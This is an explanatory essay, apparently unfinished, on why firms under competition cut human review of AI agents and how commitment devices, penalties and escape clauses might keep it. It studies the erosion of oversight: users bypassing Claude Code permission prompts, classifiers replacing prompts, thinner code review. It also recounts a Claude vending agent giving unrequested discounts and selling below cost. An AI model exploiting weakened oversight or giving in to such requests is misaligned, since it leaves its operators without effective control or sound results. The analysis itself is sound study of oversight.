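# Committing in Advance to Human Review of AI Agents Under Competitive Pressure

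## Review thresholds and what binding oneself to one means

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, acting through tools such as a payment account or a code repository, while people check on it only occasionally. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses roughly this definition and opens with an example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, to choose stock, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for drinks that the staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. By the end of the month the machine had lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console.

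AI agents now handle refunds, software and prescriptions, and firms that use them for such work often reserve some decisions for people. A review threshold is the size, type or risk of an agent's action above which a person must approve it before it takes effect. The oversight level is how much checking the agent's work gets overall, which depends on which actions people review, who reviews them and how carefully. A firm that gives each reviewer twice as many cases has lowered its oversight level without changing its threshold.

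Human review costs money and slows work down, so a firm whose rivals have cut it has a reason to cut it too. A promise of review made today may therefore be worth little in a year. Economists have studied since the 1950s, in other settings, whether a firm can bind itself in advance in a way that customers and regulators have reason to believe.

The firm committing to a review threshold usually uses a model that another company built. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses the system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. A shop that runs its refunds through Claude is a deployer and Anthropic is the provider, or developer, though one company can be both. The deployer mostly sets the threshold, since the developer can't know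 how much a $200 refund matters to a particular shop. The law gives deployers considerable freedom in setting it. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many agents fall outside the Act's high-risk class, and that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Three thresholds in use

For payments, the natural review threshold is the amount of money involved. The payments company Stripe lets a business hold any refund above a chosen amount until a designated reviewer approves it. Stripe also supplies default approval rules for agents, which cover refunds, payouts and outbound transfers, according to its *Set up two-party approvals*. Nobody can approve their own request, and a request lapses after 14 days. The business's administrators can loosen or delete any of these rules at any time, and Stripe logs the change.

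Meta uses a risk threshold to help decide which code changes need human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learned score that predicts how likely a change is to cause a failure in the live product. Changes that score below a cut-off can go in without human review if they also pass a set of fixed checks and a review by a language model. For some AI-written changes the cut-off is the 50th percentile, so the safer half meet the risk requirement. For other AI sources the default is the 20th percentile.

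Utah has temporarily waived some of its rules so that companies can test AI systems that renew existing prescriptions, with thresholds for human review that depend on both the type of case and the stage of the test. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the terms for Legion, whose system renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the AI must agree with the physician in more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the fact, with more than 99% agreement required, and then check a random sample each month. At every stage, any sign of suicidality, mania or pregnancy sends the patient to a human clinician. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, a second company, Doctronic, covers nearly 200 common medicines on similar terms, except that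 the count of 250 restarts for each class of drug.

### The refund example

In a hypothetical case, two rival firms use agents to issue refunds, and at each firm a person approves every refund above $200. Each firm gets 100,000 requests a month, 10,000 of them above that threshold. A review costs $4, so each firm spends $40,000 a month on reviews.

Now suppose one firm drops the review before it has good evidence that the agent can manage alone. It saves the $40,000 but makes more mistakes, such as paying fraudulent claims, and these cost the firm itself $10,000. The firm is $30,000 a month better off, or $3 for each large refund.

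That figure excludes the cost of mistakes to people outside the firm, such as a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses. If those costs average more than $3 per large refund, the review is worth its $4 to everyone combined, though the firm still loses money on it. The figure also excludes any business the promise of review brings in and the effect of the rival's response.

### Why a sound plan gets dropped

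Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, argued that a person who is free to reconsider a plan will generally not stick to it, even if everything turns out as expected. People give a future benefit more weight as its date comes nearer. Their plans stay consistent over time only if the weights shrink by the same proportion with every period of delay (1, *k*, *k*², and so on). Under any other pattern, their preference between two options can reverse merely because time has passed.

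Suppose that dropping review in June brings the refund firm its $30,000 that month but drives away business worth $45,000 in July. The managers give money a weight of 1 if it comes this month, 0.5 if it comes next month and 0.4 if it comes the month after. In May, they count the June gain as $15,000 and the July loss as $18,000, so they plan to keep the review. In June, they count the gain as the full $30,000 and the loss as $22,500, so they drop the review, even though they have learned nothing new since May. If the weights had been 1, *k* and *k*², both sides of the May comparison would have been the June amounts multiplied by *k*, and the managers would have made the same choice in both months.

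Economists call this time inconsistency, which means choosing the plan that is best by today's preferences while foreseeably preferring to abandon it later. Strotz described two responses. One is to precommit by taking a step now that removes the later option or makes it less attractive. The arrangement used to do this, such as a bond, a contract, a trustee or a software lock, is called a commitment device. As Strotz put it, "Inability to default is the force of the precommitment." The other response is to give up on the ideal plan and choose the best plan one will actually follow. For the refund firm, that could mean announcing a $1,000 threshold and keeping it, which is less impressive than $200 but may protect customers better than a $200 threshold that lasts only until June.

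Perfectly patient managers can run into the same trouble for another reason. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where a government would rather have no houses. If houses do stand there, dams and levees become worth building. People know this, so they build houses, and the government then builds the dams and levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but a government known to act that way would get fewer inventions. In the paper's two-period model, a policymaker who chooses afresh in the second period takes people's earlier choices as given, and so ignores how the expected policy affected them. The policymaker need not be short-sighted for this to happen, nor, in Kydland and Prescott's words, "stupid or evil".

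In the refund case, shoppers buy expensive goods from the firm partly because a person will review a large claim. After the purchase, the review is only a cost to the firm. Shoppers who foresee this doubt the promise, and the firm loses sales that a believable one would have won. The two accounts call for somewhat different remedies. Managers who distrust only their own future impatience could bind themselves privately, but if the problem is what shoppers expect, shoppers have to know that the firm is bound.

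### Gaining by losing an option

A firm can do better by having fewer choices. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), gives the classic explanation. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off than walking away. A seller who can see the bet, and who would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, has to accept that price. If the seller cannot see it, the bet is, in Schelling's words, "a needless surrender of flexibility".

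Schelling also saw how the device could fail. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. This is called renegotiation, which means changing or waiving a commitment by agreement with whoever could have enforced it.

A house buyer commits in advance to gain an advantage over the seller, whereas a deployer would mostly do so to win trust. Schelling (1980) describes a corporation's legal "right" to be sued as "the power to make a promise". Lenders would have little reason to trust a company that no court could force to repay them. Similarly, a deployer that clearly cannot drop its review may win customers who would not trust a competitor that can.

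### Temptation and evidence

Strotz thought people do not precommit more often because they are unsure what they will want or what opportunities will arise, so they will give something up to keep their options open. This is a serious objection to precommitting to human review of AI agents. The technology improves quickly, and a review that catches many errors this year may catch almost none next year. A firm that had permanently bound itself to review every refund above $200 would then keep paying $40,000 a month for reviews with almost no benefit.

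A good commitment to review stops a firm from dropping it just to make a saving that a rival has already made, while the agent is no more reliable than when the firm made the commitment. It still lets the firm drop review if new evidence emerges that review no longer does any good.

In practice the two tend to occur together. At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, with AI agents behind more than 80% of the increase, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling. Under that pressure the company raised its risk cut-off from the 25th percentile to the 50th. Adams and colleagues report that, across more than 535,000 changes that went through the automated system, engineers had to undo changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common. These results are reassuring, but the system selects low-risk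 changes, which ought to do better than the rest with or without a human reviewer, and the figures pool the whole period instead of comparing the months before and after the move. A footnote gives more relevant evidence: experts examined the incidents and judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. Meta may well have been right to loosen the rule, but an outsider would have a hard time telling.

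Utah tried to settle the matter by specifying the required evidence in advance. Its bar of 98% on 250 cases allows at most four disagreements, a number the company knew before it began. This is still a rule in the economists' sense. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer on Kydland and Prescott, notes that a rule may prescribe different actions in different circumstances, as long as it states them in advance. A term that permits departure in stated circumstances, or at a stated cost, is an escape clause. The refund firm could write one that lets it raise the $200 line once reviewers have agreed with the agent on some fixed share of several thousand large refunds, regardless of what rivals are doing.

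Fixing the required evidence in advance does not guarantee that it is the right evidence. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has about a 78% chance of not appearing in the first 250. In April 2026, eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot and warned against letting financial motives override the duty to patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) declined, on the ground that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and the company had to show consistent safety before each further step. The consumer group Public Citizen objects to the staged design itself, arguing in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that it makes human review "episodic rather than continuous". This dispute over where to set the threshold would remain even if every company kept its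 word.

### Four tests of a commitment

A commitment is credible when others have reason to expect the firm to keep it, because breaking it would do the firm more harm than good. Four questions help to judge whether a given device makes a commitment credible.

1. **Can others see a breach?** Schelling's seller had to know about the bet. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious.
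2. **Does a breach cost more than it gains?** In the refund example the gain is $30,000 every month, so two months of savings would more than cover a single forfeit of $50,000. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2010), in *Commitment devices*, distinguish hard commitments from soft ones; a hard one carries a material penalty or removes the option, and a soft one costs only embarrassment or reputation.
3. **Can the firm amend the rule alone?** If it can, it need never break the rule. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress pass economic rules which take effect only after two years, so that nobody could change them to suit the moment.
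4. **Does anyone gain from enforcing it?** A penalty that nobody has a reason to collect is not much of a penalty, and an enforcer who cares only about money may sell the firm its release.

From an outsider's point of view, a refund rule in Stripe's settings does badly on all four counts. The log of changes is kept in the firm's own account, the firm faces no penalty for deleting the rule, and customers have no standing to object. The firm can require a second person to approve changes to its approval rules, but both people work for the firm. The setting is a useful control on an agent or a careless employee, but it has almost no force as a promise to anyone else.

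The Utah pilots do better. The companies report to the state every month, and the state can modify or cancel a pilot, which would end the legal relief that the company depends on. A company cannot move itself to the next stage. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* mentions that the office and the company had already adjusted the scope of data collection "by mutual agreement" about three months in. The office considers the change consistent with the original contract, and it may be harmless. But it shows that the third test gives only part of the answer, because two parties who cannot change a rule separately can still change it together. On the fourth test, the state says that it has no financial interest in any company, which removes one motive for leniency but does not give the state a reason to be strict. Patients have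 a more direct stake, and Legion's agreement preserves their right to seek legal remedies if the system harms them.

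## How competition lowers review thresholds

The $30,000 a month that the refund firm saves by dropping review doesn't account for how the other firm responds. Shoppers move between the two, so each firm's profit depends on both firms' choices. Economists call this a game, and a very small one can explain how review disappears even though both firms would rather keep it.

### The game between two firms

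Suppose each firm makes $100,000 a month while both have a person approve refunds above $200. If one firm drops the review, it keeps the $30,000 saving and makes $130,000. It can also pay large refunds in seconds, which draws shoppers away from the slower firm and cuts that firm's profit to $50,000. (Assume the first firm spends whatever it earns from the new shoppers on attracting them.) If both drop the review, neither is faster, price cuts use up the savings, and shoppers who have heard about wrongly refused claims buy fewer expensive goods from either firm. Each firm makes $70,000.

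In tens of thousands of dollars a month, with Firm A's profit first:

| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps review** | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| **Firm A drops review** | 13, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B keeps its review, A makes 13 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping it. If B drops its review, A makes 7 by dropping and 5 by keeping. A does better by dropping in both cases, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both drop review and make 7 each, though they would have made 10 each if both had kept it. This can happen even if the managers aren't impatient, as they are in Strotz's account, and nobody believes the agent has become more reliable.

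The table counts only the firms' profits. Two firms that fix prices face the same payoff structure, since each would gain by undercutting the other, yet the law is designed to make their arrangement collapse. Any reason to help firms keep their review must therefore come from the harm that unreviewed mistakes do to people outside the firm.

### The cost of binding alone

Suppose A commits to keeping its review and B does not. B earns most by dropping its review, which leaves A with a profit of $50,000 a month. Without the commitment, A would have dropped its review too and made $70,000. Committing without B therefore costs A $20,000 a month and raises B's profit from $70,000 to $130,000.

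Schelling's house buyer gained from his bet because it changed what the seller would do, but B drops the review whether or not A is bound. To come out ahead, A needs at least $20,000 a month from others who value the commitment, such as customers or an insurer. If both firms were bound, each would make 10, which is why joint commitments appeal to rivals.

### Repetition

Firms meet every month, and that can rescue the review without any formal commitment. Suppose each firm follows a simple policy: keep the review as long as the other does, and drop it for good once the other has dropped it. Let *d* be the monthly discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives next month. Keeping the review is worth

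10 + 10*d* + 10*d*² + … = 10/(1 − *d*).

Dropping it brings 13 this month and 7 in every later month, which is worth

13 + 7*d*/(1 − *d*).

Keeping is at least as good when 10 ≥ 13(1 − *d*) + 7*d*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ 0.5. At *d* = 0.5, both plans are worth 20.

That condition is easy to meet, since a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year has a monthly discount factor of about 0.99. If the model included every relevant factor, competition between two established rivals would pose little threat to review.

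However, the calculation assumes that each firm notices at once when the other drops its review. Suppose B has a probability *p* of noticing in any month, and A keeps making 13 until then. The condition becomes *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *p*). With a 5% chance of detection each month, *d* has to be at least 0.95. The discount factor also has to reflect the chance that the rivalry ends. If A's managers see a 10% chance each month that a new model, a new owner or a new competitor will make the arrangement irrelevant, their effective factor is about 0.89, which is below 0.95, so they will drop the review.

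The temptation to drop review may also grow over time. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that AI's large gains in writing software shrink on the way to finished products because people remain a bottleneck. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so extra AI does little to make up for scarce human effort. As agents get faster, a human step therefore holds back more potential output, and removing it is worth more. If the profit from dropping review alone rose from 13 to 16, the required discount factor would rise from 0.5 to 0.67, even with instant detection.

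When the firms compete month after month, an irrevocable commitment by one of them can also undo an informal understanding that both will keep review. B keeps its review because A threatens to drop its own in return. If A has bound itself irrevocably, it cannot carry out the threat, so B can drop its review and make 13 every month. A then makes 5, when it might have made 10 if it were patient and had not bound itself. The understanding is fragile anyway, because dropping review every month is just as stable once both firms are doing it.

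### Payoffs that remove the dilemma

Suppose that dropping the review costs a firm an extra amount each month through fines, lost customers or its own fraud losses. If that amount is above $30,000, each firm does better by keeping its review whatever its rival does, so the dilemma disappears. Below $20,000, both firms still drop the review. Between those amounts, one firm drops its review and the other keeps it. At $25,000, for example, dropping still pays against a rival that keeps its review (10.5 against 10) but not against one that has dropped it (4.5 against 5). A moderate penalty may therefore protect only one firm's customers.

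Making review cheaper also removes the financial incentive to drop it. If each review cost $1 instead of $4, dropping review would save $10,000 a month, but the cost of the extra mistakes would cancel out that saving.

Shoppers can also change the firms' incentives without punishing every firm that drops review. Suppose they leave a firm without review only when its rival still offers it, so a firm that drops review alone gets 9 instead of 13. Each firm then does better by keeping review as long as it expects the other to keep it, and reliable information about the rival may be all it needs. But if both firms lack review, neither gains by restoring it alone.

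Competition looks more dangerous in models of a race to build powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first. Each team can go faster by skimping on safety. The danger can rise with more teams, more enmity between them, or better knowledge of how capable each team is. The refund firms' situation is less dangerous because neither can win the market for good in a single month, so each has something to lose later. The relevant information also differs, since the racing teams learn how far ahead or behind they are, while each refund firm needs to know whether the other still reviews its refunds.

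### Announced cuts and silent ones

A firm can lower its oversight level openly by changing the rule, or it can keep the rule and let reviews become less careful. If the refund firm doubled each reviewer's caseload, the cost per review would fall from $4 to $2, saving $20,000 a month before counting the cost of any extra mistakes. A person would still approve every large refund, so the rival would see nothing to retaliate against, and a shopper who asked about the policy would get the same answer as before.

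In August 2026, Anthropic announced a reduction in human review for Claude Code, its coding agent, which used to ask the user for permission before running many commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several plans would start in a mode where an automated classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky, mostly without asking the user. The company published its reasons and test results, and administrators can set a different default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The team that builds Claude Code has also described its own code review, which combines automated checks and AI reviewers with human approval that depends on risk. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026),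 the aim is to reduce manual review time without increasing regressions or production incidents. Because these decisions were made public, outsiders know about them, though they may disagree.

Silent cuts to review are harder to study because researchers need a firm's internal records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that were accepted) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

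The researchers estimated AI's effect on output by comparing each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that person began using AI tools. Colleagues whose AI use did not change during those months served as the comparison group. The company reached its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and under their stricter method the researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The remainder came in early 2026, when output rose for everyone, and they cannot tell from the data how much of that rise was due to AI.

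Review did not keep up. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which means that the amount of code to read rose by more than the count suggests. The company turned to automated reviewers, and human review became both rarer and thinner:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
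|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. The changes were also getting larger, so the simplest explanation is that reviewers spread a fixed amount of attention over more work, although some silent approvals may have been for clean changes that needed no comment. He et al. note that the company defined success by the number of merged pull requests, which reflected the speed-up but not the change in who was reviewing the code.

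Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the missing human comments would have caught few problems, or the automated reviewers caught the same ones. The damage may also take longer to appear. The researchers say their measures miss defects, incidents and the difficulty of maintaining the code later, so the results rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one.

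The study is also limited as evidence about competition, because the pressure came from an executive's target and the study did not measure what rivals were doing. The review figures are simple trends at one company, without a comparison group. They do show how an output target can reduce review without anyone deciding that code needs less of it. Part of the change was deliberate, though, since late in the period the company began letting some changes through on AI review and automatic approval.

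Individual users also loosen rules. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an "allow-rule" that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as permission to run anything in Python. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had used the setting that bypasses prompts or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

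When prompts did appear, users approved 97% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to say no. Most of the commands were probably harmless, but Anthropic suspects that many users approved them by reflex, and its own experiment found that people caught few dangerous commands through these prompts.

These settings can reduce human review without the employer knowing. A company's policy may state that a developer approves each command the agent runs, while half the developers have set the agent to run commands without asking. Letting the agent work without these prompts may increase output substantially. Among business customers that adopted the automated mode, people who used it shipped about 25% more pull requests than people who did not, though keen users may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic also has an interest in showing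 that prompts work badly and that its replacement works well. The settings data are more convincing than the productivity figure because they record what users did.

### Evidence from other industries

None of this isolates the effect of competition. Researchers have come closer in older industries where firms are paid to check something and can lose customers by being strict.

In many places, for example, private garages test vehicle emissions on the government's behalf, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Passing a car that should fail is illegal, and the pollution harms people outside the transaction. The logic is close to that of the refund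 game, with lenient testing in place of dropped review.

A driver wants to pass the test, honestly or not, while a shopper may want a person to review a large claim. Competition pushes firms to provide what customers want and can see, so it weakens review when customers notice speed and price but cannot tell how carefully claims were checked.

In credit rating, the customer pays for the check and other people rely on it. Moody's and S&P had long dominated the market when a third agency, Fitch, gained a substantial share. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two incumbents' ratings rose as Fitch grew. The ratings also became less closely tied to the yields investors demanded and worse at predicting default. An agency could loosen its standards without announcing it, by keeping the same letter grades and awarding the better ones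 more freely.

That result is open to dispute, because an agency that inflates its ratings risks its reputation. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined Fitch's effect on corporate bond ratings in light of this argument. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that, between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's rated government debt higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. It also finds that regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

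Carmakers have cheated on their own emissions tests, most famously Volkswagen, which installed devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car ran during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research which found that fiercer competition was associated with more cheating. The research combined data on actual emissions, prices, the strictness of standards and measures of competition, such as the number of close substitutes for each model.

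Uber's self-driving test program is a closer match for an AI agent under human supervision. In late 2017 the company cut the number of operators in each test vehicle from two to one. On March 18, 2018, one of its vehicles struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the lone operator was looking at a phone. A second operator might have noticed the phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators contributed. Uber was competing with Waymo and others to launch driverless taxis, but this does not prove that competition led to the cut.

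Competition can also have the opposite effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* summarises a study in which firms that had engaged in misconduct later did worse in their product markets, but only if they faced competitive pressure. Firms under such pressure also tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. This makes sense if customers learn about the misconduct and can switch to a competitor. If the same were true in the refund game, a firm that dropped review alone would get a payoff of less than 13.

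### Firms that tightened review

Human review of AI agents' work has increased in some software projects. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for code written by people. Developers may have trusted the agents too much at first and then become more careful. However, many of these projects have no paying customers to lose, so they are weak evidence about firms under competitive pressure.

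The result also depends on what counts as review. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who assigned the agent the work. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that other research finds that reviewers become less careful over time.

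Surveys of businesses suggest a similar turn towards caution. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents said their organizations let agents make some production changes without human review or were building systems to allow it within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

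Company policies don't usually change that much in one month. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organizations with autonomous agents. Even with random sampling, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and each survey drew on a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but the figure fell among them too, from 88% to 61%.

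Respondents had a reason for caution. Of those whose organizations test agents before release, 61% said that an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. But there was almost no change, from 31% to 30%, in the share who named human review as the area of reliability spending likely to grow most. A firm can easily tell a survey that it will keep human approval, but keeping it will require reviewers.

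Amazon is the best-known firm reported to have tightened its rules. In March 2026 its shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, including one that left customers unable to check out for six hours. The *Financial Times* obtained an internal email and a briefing about the problems. It reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

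Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents that seem to conflict with this account. An early version of the briefing named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, also wrote that the company would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

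That friction was meant to be temporary. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, citing a *Business Insider* report on the documents, says that the policy covered about 335 systems whose failure can directly affect customers. If the policy applied to every change in those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote the code, Amazon could have tightened review considerably and still be right that it had no new rule specifically for AI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, openly confirmed that it had introduced a separate measure after an earlier outage, "mandatory peer review for production access", though The Stack points out that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer.

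Amazon's response fits the refund game fairly well. When customers cannot check out, Amazon loses sales within minutes, so it bears most of the cost of a mistake it could have prevented. A wrongly refused refund costs the shopper far more than the shop, so the shop has much less reason to slow down.

A 90-day policy that began in March would have expired in June unless the company renewed it, and there is no firm evidence that the reported sign-off rule lasted beyond then. In October, Amazon revised its guidelines for the software engineer role. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) contains the memo explaining the change, in which engineers are told that the company prefers to judge them by long-term outcomes. The memo concerns engineers' roles, not the approval of code changes, but it warns that any definition of good AI-assisted practice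 written now would probably look "antiquated" within a year.

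## Who asks to be bound, and at what price

Amazon's warning that standards for AI-assisted work quickly become outdated gives firms a reason to avoid binding promises about review. A firm would still want to be bound only if it expected to be tempted to drop the review and thought that doing so would be a mistake. Economists have looked for this kind of foresight mainly in individuals, by offering commitment devices to savers, smokers and gym members and counting how many accept.

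### Why few people want a commitment device

In *Commitment Contracts* (2009), an early version of their review of commitment devices, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson describe a runner who, before a ten-mile training run, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any of it. A runner who trusted herself to stick to her plan would gain nothing by signing, and even a slight chance of having to walk, because of a twisted ankle for example, would deter her. A runner signs only if she expects to want to walk later and thinks now that walking would be a mistake.

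Economists call people who fully foresee their own temptation "sophisticated" and people who don't foresee it at all "naive". Most people seem to be somewhere in between. Bryan and colleagues point out that the runner who wants to walk at mile six could be right, because she may know more about the pain than she did at the start. Likewise, a manager who wants to drop review in June may know more about the agent than they did in May, when they promised to keep it.

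The refund firm's impatient managers can put a price on a device that forces them to keep their review in June. In May they value the June saving at $15,000 and the July loss of business at $18,000, so the device is worth $3,000 to them. Now suppose there is a probability *q* that the agent becomes reliable enough by June that dropping review would lose no business at all. In that case the device costs them the $15,000 saving. Its expected value in May is

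3,000(1 − *q*) − 15,000*q*,

which is positive only if *q* is below one in six. At *q* = 10%, the managers would pay at most $1,200.

Naivety further reduces demand for commitment. Managers who think they have an even chance of resisting the temptation on their own expect only half the benefit, so they no longer want to commit once *q* reaches one in eleven. Fully naive managers expect no benefit, so they refuse if there is any chance that the agent will improve.

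Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, finds much the same in a fuller model of a person who keeps putting off a one-hour task. The effort cost varies from day to day and averages $20, and each day of delay costs $5, or $1,825 over a year. The person gives everything after today a weight of 0.7. With a typical spread in the daily effort cost, this person would still turn down a free device that forced immediate action, preferring to wait for an easier day. Other plausible numbers do produce demand for the device, but charging $5 for it eliminates most of that demand. Laibson calls commitment "a hothouse flower" and observes that hardly any commitment devices have appeared in the marketplace without help from behavioral economists or their students.

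### Offering the device

Some people agree to lock up their savings without compensation. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment in which a rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 clients an account that locked their savings until a date or an amount they chose. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, and 202 clients (28%) opened it. After a year, average savings in the group assigned to receive the offer had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) relative to the control group, or about 81% of what clients had held at the start.

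A minority of savers produced most of this effect, since half of the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. But people who had used the lock seemed to like it. Of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date, clients left the money in 109. The bank also allowed early withdrawals for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move out of the area, but nobody made one in the first six months.

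The clients could also add a softer commitment by paying a small fee for a locked money box to which the bank kept the key. They could still break the box open, but 167 of the 202 clients bought one. Only two signed up for automatic transfers into the locked account, although many of the others rarely used the account the transfers would have come from.

The same bank later offered smokers a stricter contract, described in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010). Smokers could deposit money for six months, without interest, and then take a urine test for nicotine. Anyone who failed or skipped the test forfeited the whole deposit to charity. Only 11% signed up, staking an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

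Offering the contract raised the share of smokers who passed a surprise test at 12 months by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points, a large effect given how few had signed. Still, 66% of those who signed failed to quit. They may have overestimated their willpower, or known the odds and thought a serious attempt worth the risk. Clients who failed had deposited less, which limited their losses. In a savings experiment by Anett John, also in the Philippines, many customers likewise defaulted on contracts they had chosen.

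People are more willing to risk money that researchers give them than their own. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) lists take-up rates from 33 studies of commitment devices offered for free. For contracts with a penalty, average take-up was 22% when participants staked their own money and 47% when the researchers supplied it. The studies also differed in their populations and tasks, so the source of the money probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

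Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, let data-entry workers in India choose a contract that cut their pay if they missed a target and paid nothing extra if they beat it. Take-up was 36%, and workers produced more when they had the option. This is closer to a firm's problem than smoking is, because the workers were committing to routine work that somebody else was paying for.

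Demand for a commitment device can fall sharply once it has a price. In *Working Over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had participants plan how to spread tedious tasks over several weeks, then let them choose again. When a device that favored the original plan was free, 59% wanted it. Laibson points out that it was not popular at any price above zero. He mentions one exception, Frank Schilbach's experiment on drinking in India, in which participants were willing to give up money for an incentive to stay sober.

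### Contracts for going to the gym more, and less

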